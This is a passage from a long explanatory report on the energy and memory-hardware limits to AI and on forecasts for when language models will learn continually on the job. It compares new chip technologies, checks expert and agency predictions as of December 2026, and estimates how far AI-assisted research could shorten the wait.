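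Flash memory, which stores data in phones and memory cards, could partly ease these limits. SanDisk has proposed stacking flash chips in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson estimate that such a stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM4 stack of the same speed. It might use up to twice the power, so it wouldn't save energy per bit, though a company might need fewer chips to hold a large model. Flash also wears out when data is rewritten often, so it would suit fixed weights or a reference library that changes slowly, but not a cache that grows with every token. A model that updated its weights once a day could probably use it, but one like Hope, which changes its weights while it reads, could not.

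### Computing in or near the memory

The most direct remedy is to do the arithmetic inside the memory. In the digital version, manufacturers put small processors beside the banks of cells on a DRAM chip, so data travels a fraction of a millimetre and only results leave the chip. Samsung, SK Hynix and the French company UPMEM have built such chips.

The analogue version computes with the memory cells themselves, so the weights don't have to move. Each cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance, and the input arrives as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, so it represents the input multiplied by the weight. Cells in the same column share a wire, which carries the sum of their currents. If two cells have conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the wire carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamperes.

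In one of the largest demonstrations, IBM researchers ran a speech recognition model with 45 million weights on five analogue chips in 2023. Llama 3 70B has about 1,500 times as many weights. IBM reported up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt for the chips alone, not a complete server. Analogue chips also have to convert their results into digital numbers, and small errors in the cells reduce accuracy.

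The analogue method suits fixed weights much better than a cache, because writing to the cells is slow. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, describes a flash-based design that its developers estimate could cut the data moving on and off the chip by a factor of up to 1,000. But for the long-context user above, the shared weights accounted for only 0.26 of the 9.4 joules. The analogue method would save the most energy for a single user with a short context, such as someone running a model on a phone.

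Digital processors inside DRAM could handle a cache, but Ma and Patterson doubt that data centres will use them for language models. Each small processor can reach only the 32 to 64 megabytes in its own bank, so software would have to divide a 42-gigabyte cache among roughly 650 to 1,300 banks and combine the results. Manufacturers also optimise the DRAM process for storage, so processors made with it are slower and use more power.

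Ma and Patterson prefer to keep memory and processors on separate chips but place them closer together. One version puts processors in the base layer of an HBM stack. This leaves the bandwidth unchanged and cuts power by a factor of two to three, because data travels a shorter distance. A more ambitious version bonds DRAM directly onto the processor. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) cites an energy of 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit for this design, 77 to 83 per cent less than for HBM.

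Those percentages apply only to reading the memory. The H200's memory used 35 per cent of the chip's power limit when reading at full speed, so a saving of 83 per cent there would cut the chip's total by about 29 per cent. Shorter paths would probably save some energy on the processor too. But a processor under a stack of memory is hard to cool, and Ma and Patterson suggest running it more slowly. The industry also lacks a standard connection between processor and memory that would let buyers combine chips from different companies.

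*RPU* proposes a simpler option, an HBM stack with less memory. A system with enough ordinary HBM to run a model very fast would use only 7.9 per cent of that memory. A smaller stack has shorter wires and would use an estimated 1.45 picojoules a bit, less than half the 3.44 that *RPU* gives for ordinary HBM. Each gigabyte would cost 1.81 times as much. The proposal would save scarce memory when contexts are short, but users with 42-gigabyte caches need the capacity.

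Standard HBM alone is not solving the energy problem. Olgun and colleagues used their measurements to model HBM4 and found that at full speed it needs about as much energy per bit as its predecessor, or up to 6 per cent less at lower voltages. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore almost double the power.

### Light instead of copper

An electrical signal loses more energy the longer its wire is, while light loses very little in a glass fibre. Optical links therefore save energy between racks and increasingly between chips. But they need lasers and converters at both ends, and over the few millimetres between a processor and its HBM, the energy these use cancels much of the saving.

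Of these technologies, optical links are also the closest to ordinary use. In 2025, Nvidia announced network switches with optical converters in the same package as the switch chip and claimed 3.5 times better power efficiency. The claim covers the network equipment, not the processors and memory that use most of a server's electricity. Manufacturers still have to align the fibres precisely and make converters reliable enough to sit next to a hot chip, where they are hard to replace.

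Researchers also want to compute with light. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) describes OptiDecode, a design that regenerates keys and values optically so the processor fetches less from memory. For a model with 175 billion weights and 32K tokens of context, OptiDecode would use an estimated 37 to 43 per cent less energy for attention than three Nvidia chips were measured to use.

This compares calculated energy use for OptiDecode with measurements of real GPUs. The measured GPUs used 1.5 to 1.9 times as much energy as they would at their rated power and peak memory speed, which puts their ideal energy use at about 3.0 to 3.9 microjoules per token per layer. OptiDecode's estimates, 3.3 to 3.7 microjoules, fall in the same range. Most of the saving could therefore disappear if a real optical machine fell as far short of its ideal as real GPUs do. The estimates also cover only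 attention.

### Brain-inspired chips

In a brain, the synapses between neurons both store what the brain has learned and take part in its computation. Brain-inspired (neuromorphic) chips copy this by placing memory beside each group of artificial neurons. In many of these chips, the neurons communicate through brief pulses. Each neuron adds up the pulses it receives, sends one when the total passes a threshold, and uses little energy the rest of the time. Some chips can also adjust the connections between neurons during use, based on when pulses arrive.

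Intel's Hala Point, built in 2024, is among the largest neuromorphic computers. It has 1,152 chips with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each far more complicated than an artificial one. Intel built Hala Point for research, and its efficiency figures come from much smaller tasks than running a leading language model.

Pulses save energy when most neurons are silent. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every number in a layer takes part in processing each token, so converting the model directly to pulses loses much of that saving. Researchers would need models that are mostly silent but just as capable, and a good way to train them at scale. These chips also appeal to people who want continual learning, because they can learn during use. But a chip that adjusts its connections locally still has to keep new learning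 from overwriting old knowledge, and nobody has shown that the available learning rules can do this for a large language model.

### Probabilistic and reversible computing

Ordinary chips use enough energy to keep a 0 from turning into a 1 by accident. A probabilistic chip instead uses circuits that flip at random because of electrical noise, and the surrounding circuits set how often each one is a 1. Many such circuits, when connected, can produce random samples from a complicated distribution, such as the set of plausible images, with very little energy.

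In 2025, the start-up Extropic estimated from simulations that its chip design, which is built for random sampling, could match GPUs on a small, simple image benchmark with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Language models also use random sampling to pick each token, but nearly all of their work is calculating the probabilities to sample from. To save much energy with such a chip, developers would have to replace today's language models with a kind that does most of its work by sampling, and then show that it scales.

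Reversible computing aims to recover energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. An ordinary circuit charges a wire to write a 1 and drains it to write a 0, which turns the stored energy into heat. A reversible circuit instead moves the charge gradually back to its supply. Taking ten times as long to charge a wire cuts the energy lost to roughly a tenth. The circuit's computations must also be able to run backwards, so that it never needs to discard information.

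So far, companies and universities have shown this only in small test circuits, and the savings don't include the power supply and memory of a full computer. Speed is a more serious obstacle, because a site using chips that ran at a tenth of the speed would need ten times as many for the same output. Since hardware costs a large AI site far more than electricity does, the chips would have to be extremely cheap to be worth using, though a company that can't get more power at any price might still want them.

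### The Landauer limit and the brain's 20 watts

Supporters of new hardware often point out how far today's chips are from what physics allows. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reading one bit from HBM takes 6.9 × 10⁻¹² joules, about 2.4 billion times as much.

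The comparison shows that the laws of physics allow much more efficient computers, but not how or when one could be built. The limit applies to erasing a bit arbitrarily slowly. It excludes the energy needed to send the bit through a wire, operate quickly and keep errors rare enough. Closing a gap of 2.4 billion would take 31 doublings of performance per watt, or more than 60 years even at the pace of the past decade. The limit also doesn't apply to all computing, since reversible computers could in principle use less energy by not erasing bits.

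The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one H100 GPU may draw 700, so a physical system can learn for decades on very little power. But the brain evolved over a long time, its neurons are at least a million times slower than transistors, and engineers don't know which of its features they would have to copy.

The gap is also smaller per token than in watts, because a GPU serves many people at once. Somebody speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so the brain uses roughly 6 joules per token. The Llama model with its 42-gigabyte cache needs about 9.4 joules per token at the GPU board, and a small model that serves hundreds of short requests together can need less than 0.1. The comparison is inexact because the brain is also seeing, moving a body and storing the conversation. Machines can already match or beat the brain in energy per token, but they remain far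 behind in learning from a conversation while it happens, and using less energy per bit wouldn't by itself change that.

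## Forecasts of when each limit will be overcome, and the record of earlier ones

Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job as people do range from 2026 to the 2040s. For electricity, forecasters mostly estimate how much data centres will use in 2030, and hardly any name a year when the shortage will end. Several forecasts on both topics are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Dates for learning on the job

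Patel has set the clearest target. In June 2025, he gave 2032 as his median date for an AI that can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months on the job, an AI video editor would have to understand his taste and his audience as well as a human editor would. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted that AI companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

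*Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey of AI safety researchers, also collects forecasts by other people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied to Patel in June 2025, giving even odds of a solution by the end of 2028. His date depends on AI first becoming better than people at programming. He thinks research would then speed up so much that methods that had seemed years away would arrive within months.

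Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that fixing the weaknesses of AI agents would take about a decade. The lack of continual learning is only one of those weaknesses, along with poor use of computers, so it could be fixed well before the others. Transformer quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

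Neither Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, nor OpenAI seems to have published a separate date for continual learning. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a critical forum post, objects that Hassabis expects the missing breakthroughs soon although he seems unsure what all of them are. It suggests forecasting each research problem separately, which would make such predictions much easier to check. The post also recalls that Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would take over 90 per cent of coding by September, which it says was not true even at Anthropic. OpenAI does have a date for a related goal. It wants to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

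The seven researchers surveyed gave widely different estimates of the chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50 per cent, three of them below 30, and the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. One who answered 40 per cent would have said 65 for working prototypes that were too expensive, unreliable or insecure for wide use. The organisers call the survey "fairly low-effort", and seven people from one field can't represent AI researchers in general.

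Forecasting platforms add little. *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, a question on which people bet play money, stood at 40 per cent in September 2025. A breakthrough counts only if it is conceptual, applies to general language models and goes beyond a paper with good results. The conditions are sensible, but so few people had bet that the percentage deserves hardly any weight.

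### The prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, saying in December 2025 that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. He didn't specify a test, so whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as satisfying.

AI products still store experience mainly as notes, which is how Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* described ChatGPT and Claude Code in November 2026. *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (Tech.eu, 2 December 2026) said that the models companies use do not learn continuously and, like new employees, need the same guidance repeatedly. The article profiles a start-up that has reason to stress the problem because it sells a remedy, but the description fits the products covered earlier.

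Research went further. On 27 October, Behrouz and Mirrokni of Google presented a method that gives a model regular periods of "sleep". As Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes it, the model works like this:

1. While people use it, the model keeps new information in short-term parts of the network.
2. It then stops taking input, and training transfers the information to small groups of weights that were previously dormant. This is meant to leave older knowledge intact.
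3. The model clears the short-term parts so that it can use them again.
4. It generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them and trains on the ones that remain.

The model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another, and its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell. Douglas's prediction depended on results of this kind, but Google has so far published this one only as research. The underlying paper had also been public since September 2025, three months before he made the prediction.

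Other attempts at continual learning still have far to go. In a preprint from 16 November, Fan, Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights and test the result, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, as continual learning requires. Three smaller models made no edit or damaged themselves.

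If "satisfying" means that a widely used model learns a job over months and keeps what it learned, Douglas's prediction has almost certainly failed, with less than a month of 2026 left. The prediction holds up better if notes count as memory. Leading models began to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers during the year, which is clear progress. But the best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, and few employers would be satisfied with a worker who learned so little from experience.

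The same evidence bears on Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast, made in February 2026, that saved skills and context would be "plenty good enough" and that this would be clear within the year. Dean Ball, another commentator, had just seen Claude Opus 4.6 look up a problem that had come up two months earlier in an unrelated project and plan around it. Such examples show that Mowshowitz was right about the method companies would use. But people still dispute whether it is good enough, so he was wrong that this would be clear within the year. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted only that note-based learning would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and this more modest forecast is on course.

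Patel still held this view in June 2026, when he wrote *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The *AI 2027* scenario can also be checked soon, since in it the leading model's weights change daily by early 2027.

### How energy projections have turned out

The IEA has the better record so far, though a short one. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, from about 415 to 485 terawatt-hours, as the agency had projected. But it published that projection in April 2025, when more than a quarter of the year was over. The IEA also has to estimate actual use, so a mistake in its method could affect both the projection and the estimate used to check it. Between April and November 2026, the agency raised its projection for 2030 from 950 to 1,000 terawatt-hours.

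Gartner has raised its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2026 by 13 per cent, from 500 to 565 terawatt-hours, according to TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* If both forecasts started from the same 447 terawatt-hours for 2025, the growth Gartner expects in 2026 has more than doubled, from 12 per cent to 26 per cent.

In 2025, NERC also raised its forecast of ten-year growth in North American summer peak demand by 69 per cent from a year earlier. All three organisations have recently revised their figures upwards, but the next revision may not go the same way, because NERC's figure depends partly on planned data centres that may never open.

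None of them gives a date when supply will catch up. The IEA thinks growth could speed up after 2030, once investment has relieved the bottlenecks. Tom's Hardware reports that Gartner expects the grid to fall short by about then, so in Gartner's forecast the shortage would be getting worse when the IEA thinks it could ease. Money could be less of an obstacle. TechRadar cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that grids may need $720 billion by the end of the decade. At their 2025 rate, five technology companies invest more than that in two years.

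### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

The best-known forecast of whether power will stop AI from growing is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, which would exceed GPT-4's by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI thought power was likely to become the limit first, followed by the capacity to make chips.

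The run would need about 5,300 times as many operations as the largest Llama 3 model. At the efficiency of Meta's H100s, the chips would use about 97 terawatt-hours, or 41 gigawatts for 100 days. If chips become 30 to 40 per cent more efficient each year for seven years, those available in 2030 would need 3.9 to 6.5 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment would need additional power. No site in operation today has that much power, but several linked sites could supply it.

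In April 2025, Epoch AI published a more specific extrapolation. If trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported. The largest system at the time, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. To get from there to 9 gigawatts, the record has to double about every 12.6 months, which allows a check along the way:

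| Date | Power on a steady path to 9 GW | Epoch AI's estimate for the largest site |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 850 MW | 1,037 MW (New Carlisle) |
| Mid-2028 | 2,400 MW | 2,263 MW (Fairwater, planned) |
| June 2030 | 9,000 MW | – |

So far, construction has kept up with the path. The difference in 2026 is within the margin of error, and the two columns may not count cooling in the same way. The last step is the least certain because large sites take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, but that Meta's Hyperion, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, takes four to five. If a 9-gigawatt site took as long as Hyperion, its developer would have had to start by mid-2026. Companies that missed that date could still reach the total by linking sites.

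Delays at individual sites have been shorter than critics might expect. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's site in Abilene, aimed for 1.2 gigawatts by 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for November was 824 megawatts for computing, or roughly a gigawatt with cooling and other overheads, which suggests a delay of months.

Epoch AI's ranking of the obstacles looks less secure because companies also ran short of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, although Gartner agrees that power is already the limit. For now, chips seem to be holding companies back at least as much as electricity. Going beyond 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take new power plants and much more chip production, according to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, so both obstacles would return.

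### What a trend can and can't predict

Chip efficiency is the easiest part of the problem to extrapolate. If performance per watt grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes to multiply by m is:

years = ln m / ln(1 + g)

If performance per watt grows by 30 per cent a year, it doubles in 2.6 years and increases tenfold in 8.8. At 40 per cent, the rate that Epoch AI reports, doubling takes 2.1 years and a tenfold increase takes 6.8. At these rates, new chips would reach ten times the performance per watt of 2026 chips between 2033 and 2035. Data centres as a whole would reach that level later, because they also run older chips. If operators keep their chips for five years and buy the same number every year, the average chip in use is about two years behind the newest.

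If AI-focused data centres use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, as the IEA projects, and do 3.7 to 5.4 times as much work per joule, they could do roughly 11 to 16 times as much computation. Better software would let them run still more AI. Demand could still use up all the added capacity, as it did in 2025.

Software can improve faster than chips because a company can install a better serving program on every machine it owns within days, at almost no cost per copy. A new chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed, and the old one keeps running until it is worth replacing. Power lines are slower still because each one needs its own route, permits, equipment and construction crew. This is why efficiency has improved by 40 per cent a year for chips and much more for software, while a new power line takes about as long to complete as it did a few years ago, or longer.

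Continual learning has no comparable trend. Efficiency can be measured in joules, and its many small gains average out to a steady trend. Nobody knows how many steps remain before a model learns like a person, or how to measure progress toward that point. The tests from 2026 may eventually provide a measure, but a few months of results from one card game can't support a forecast for 2032.

Without a trend, one can at least ask how long the problem has been open. Researchers observed catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago. If nobody has any idea whether the search is near its beginning or its end, the chance that it ends within the next t years, after T years without success, is:

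chance = t / (T + t)

With T = 35, the chance is 3 per cent for the next year and 15 per cent for the next six. Both figures are probably far too low, because more people work on the problem now, with vastly more computing power. Counting effort instead of years makes more sense. If researchers do as much work on the problem in the next five years as in the previous 35, the chance over those five years is 50 per cent. Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Patel is about how quickly that work will accumulate.

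### Can AI-assisted research shorten the wait?

A comment on Patel's December essay argues for a much earlier date. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, but within a few years AI is doing nearly all programming and much of the analysis of experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years might shrink to one to three. Research would have to run about five times as fast as before.

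The best evidence on the actual speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If this means 80 per cent of the increase in pace, AI alone would have made improvement about 1.8 times as fast.

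That is more than some experts expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also says the acceleration is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. In *AI #193*, he quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies have legal reasons to mention every risk to investors, so METR's report is stronger evidence.

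METR's assessment also has weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The index of progress covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff reported being up to 12 times as productive with the latest model, but METR gives these informal polls very little weight because a faster programmer doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

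The result may not carry over to continual learning either. Patel argues in his June essay that AI companies make fast progress where they can run thousands of attempts on identical copies of a problem. He thinks progress on computer use has been slower partly because a company can't send a thousand agents to try the same purchase on Amazon. Building a business or winning a court case is harder still, since each attempt takes months and happens only once. AI can help write and run experiments on new learning methods, but testing whether a model learns a job over six months still takes six months.

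He also finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will discover the method that people have failed to find for decades. This objection is weaker, because a system doesn't need an ability in order to help design it, and METR found that people still direct the work at Anthropic, with AI mainly assisting them.

The effect on total time can be estimated with a simple formula:

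total time = a + b / s

Here a is the time that AI can't shorten, b is the time it can, and s is the speed-up. For illustration, suppose Patel's date of 2032 leaves six years of research, two of which go into long tests and large training runs. Suppose also that a new power line takes five years, including six months of studies and planning that AI could do faster.

| Project | Without AI | Twice the speed | Ten times the speed |
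|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 6 years | 4 years | 2.4 years |
| New power line | 5 years | 4.75 years | 4.55 years |

A twofold speed-up would move Patel's median from 2032 to about the end of 2030. Even a tenfold speed-up would move it only to 2029, slightly later than Kokotajlo's date. The power line would open only a few months earlier.

AI could also help with electricity by writing more efficient serving software, helping to design chips, and finding spare capacity on existing power lines. The IEA considers the last of these important for avoiding some slow and costly grid expansions. These gains depend on energy companies, which named a lack of digital skills in an IEA survey as the biggest barrier to using more AI. Open-data policies also cover only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption, so outside developers often lack the information they need.

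AI can draft a permit application in an afternoon, but it can't shorten a legal period for objections, persuade a county's voters or wind the copper in a transformer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts a similar divide in science, with physical work advancing less than digital work by 2030. The new drugs that regulators will approve by then, for instance, are already in development. Likewise, most power lines that will open by 2030 are already being planned or built.

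Faster research could prolong the power shortage. If better models arrive twice as fast and people want to use them for more tasks, demand for electricity could grow faster, while substations would still take almost as long to build.

### Forecasts and their status in December 2026

| Forecast | What would count as success | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas, December 2025: during 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | None stated | Failed on a strict reading, partial progress if notes count |
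| Mowshowitz, February 2026: clear within the year | Skills and context are good enough | Models keep improving every few months | Right about the method, still disputed whether it is enough |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025: even odds by end of 2028 | AI learns white-collar jobs like a person | AI greatly speeds up research | Open; research at Anthropic about twice as fast |
| Patel, June 2025: median 2032 | The same | None stated | Open |
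| Karpathy, October 2025: about a decade | Agents without today's main weaknesses | Steady work on all of them | Open |
| Sutskever, November 2025: 5 to 20 years | AI learns as well as a person | None stated | Open |
| Epoch AI, 2024: by 2030 | A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations | Enough power and chips | Open; memory chips now scarce as well |
| Epoch AI, April 2025: June 2030 | A leading supercomputer that needs 9 GW | Trends continue | On course until mid-2028 if Fairwater opens on time |
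| IEA, April 2026: until at least end of 2027 | The shortage of high-bandwidth memory ends | None stated | Samsung's HBM4 for 2027 already sold out |
| IEA, April 2026: faster growth possible after 2030 | Bottlenecks no longer hold back data centres | Investment in energy equipment and chip making | Open; projection for 2030 since raised to 1,000 TWh |
| Gartner, 2026: by 2030 | Use passes 1,200 TWh and the grid can't keep up | None stated | Open; figure for 2026 already raised by 13 per cent |
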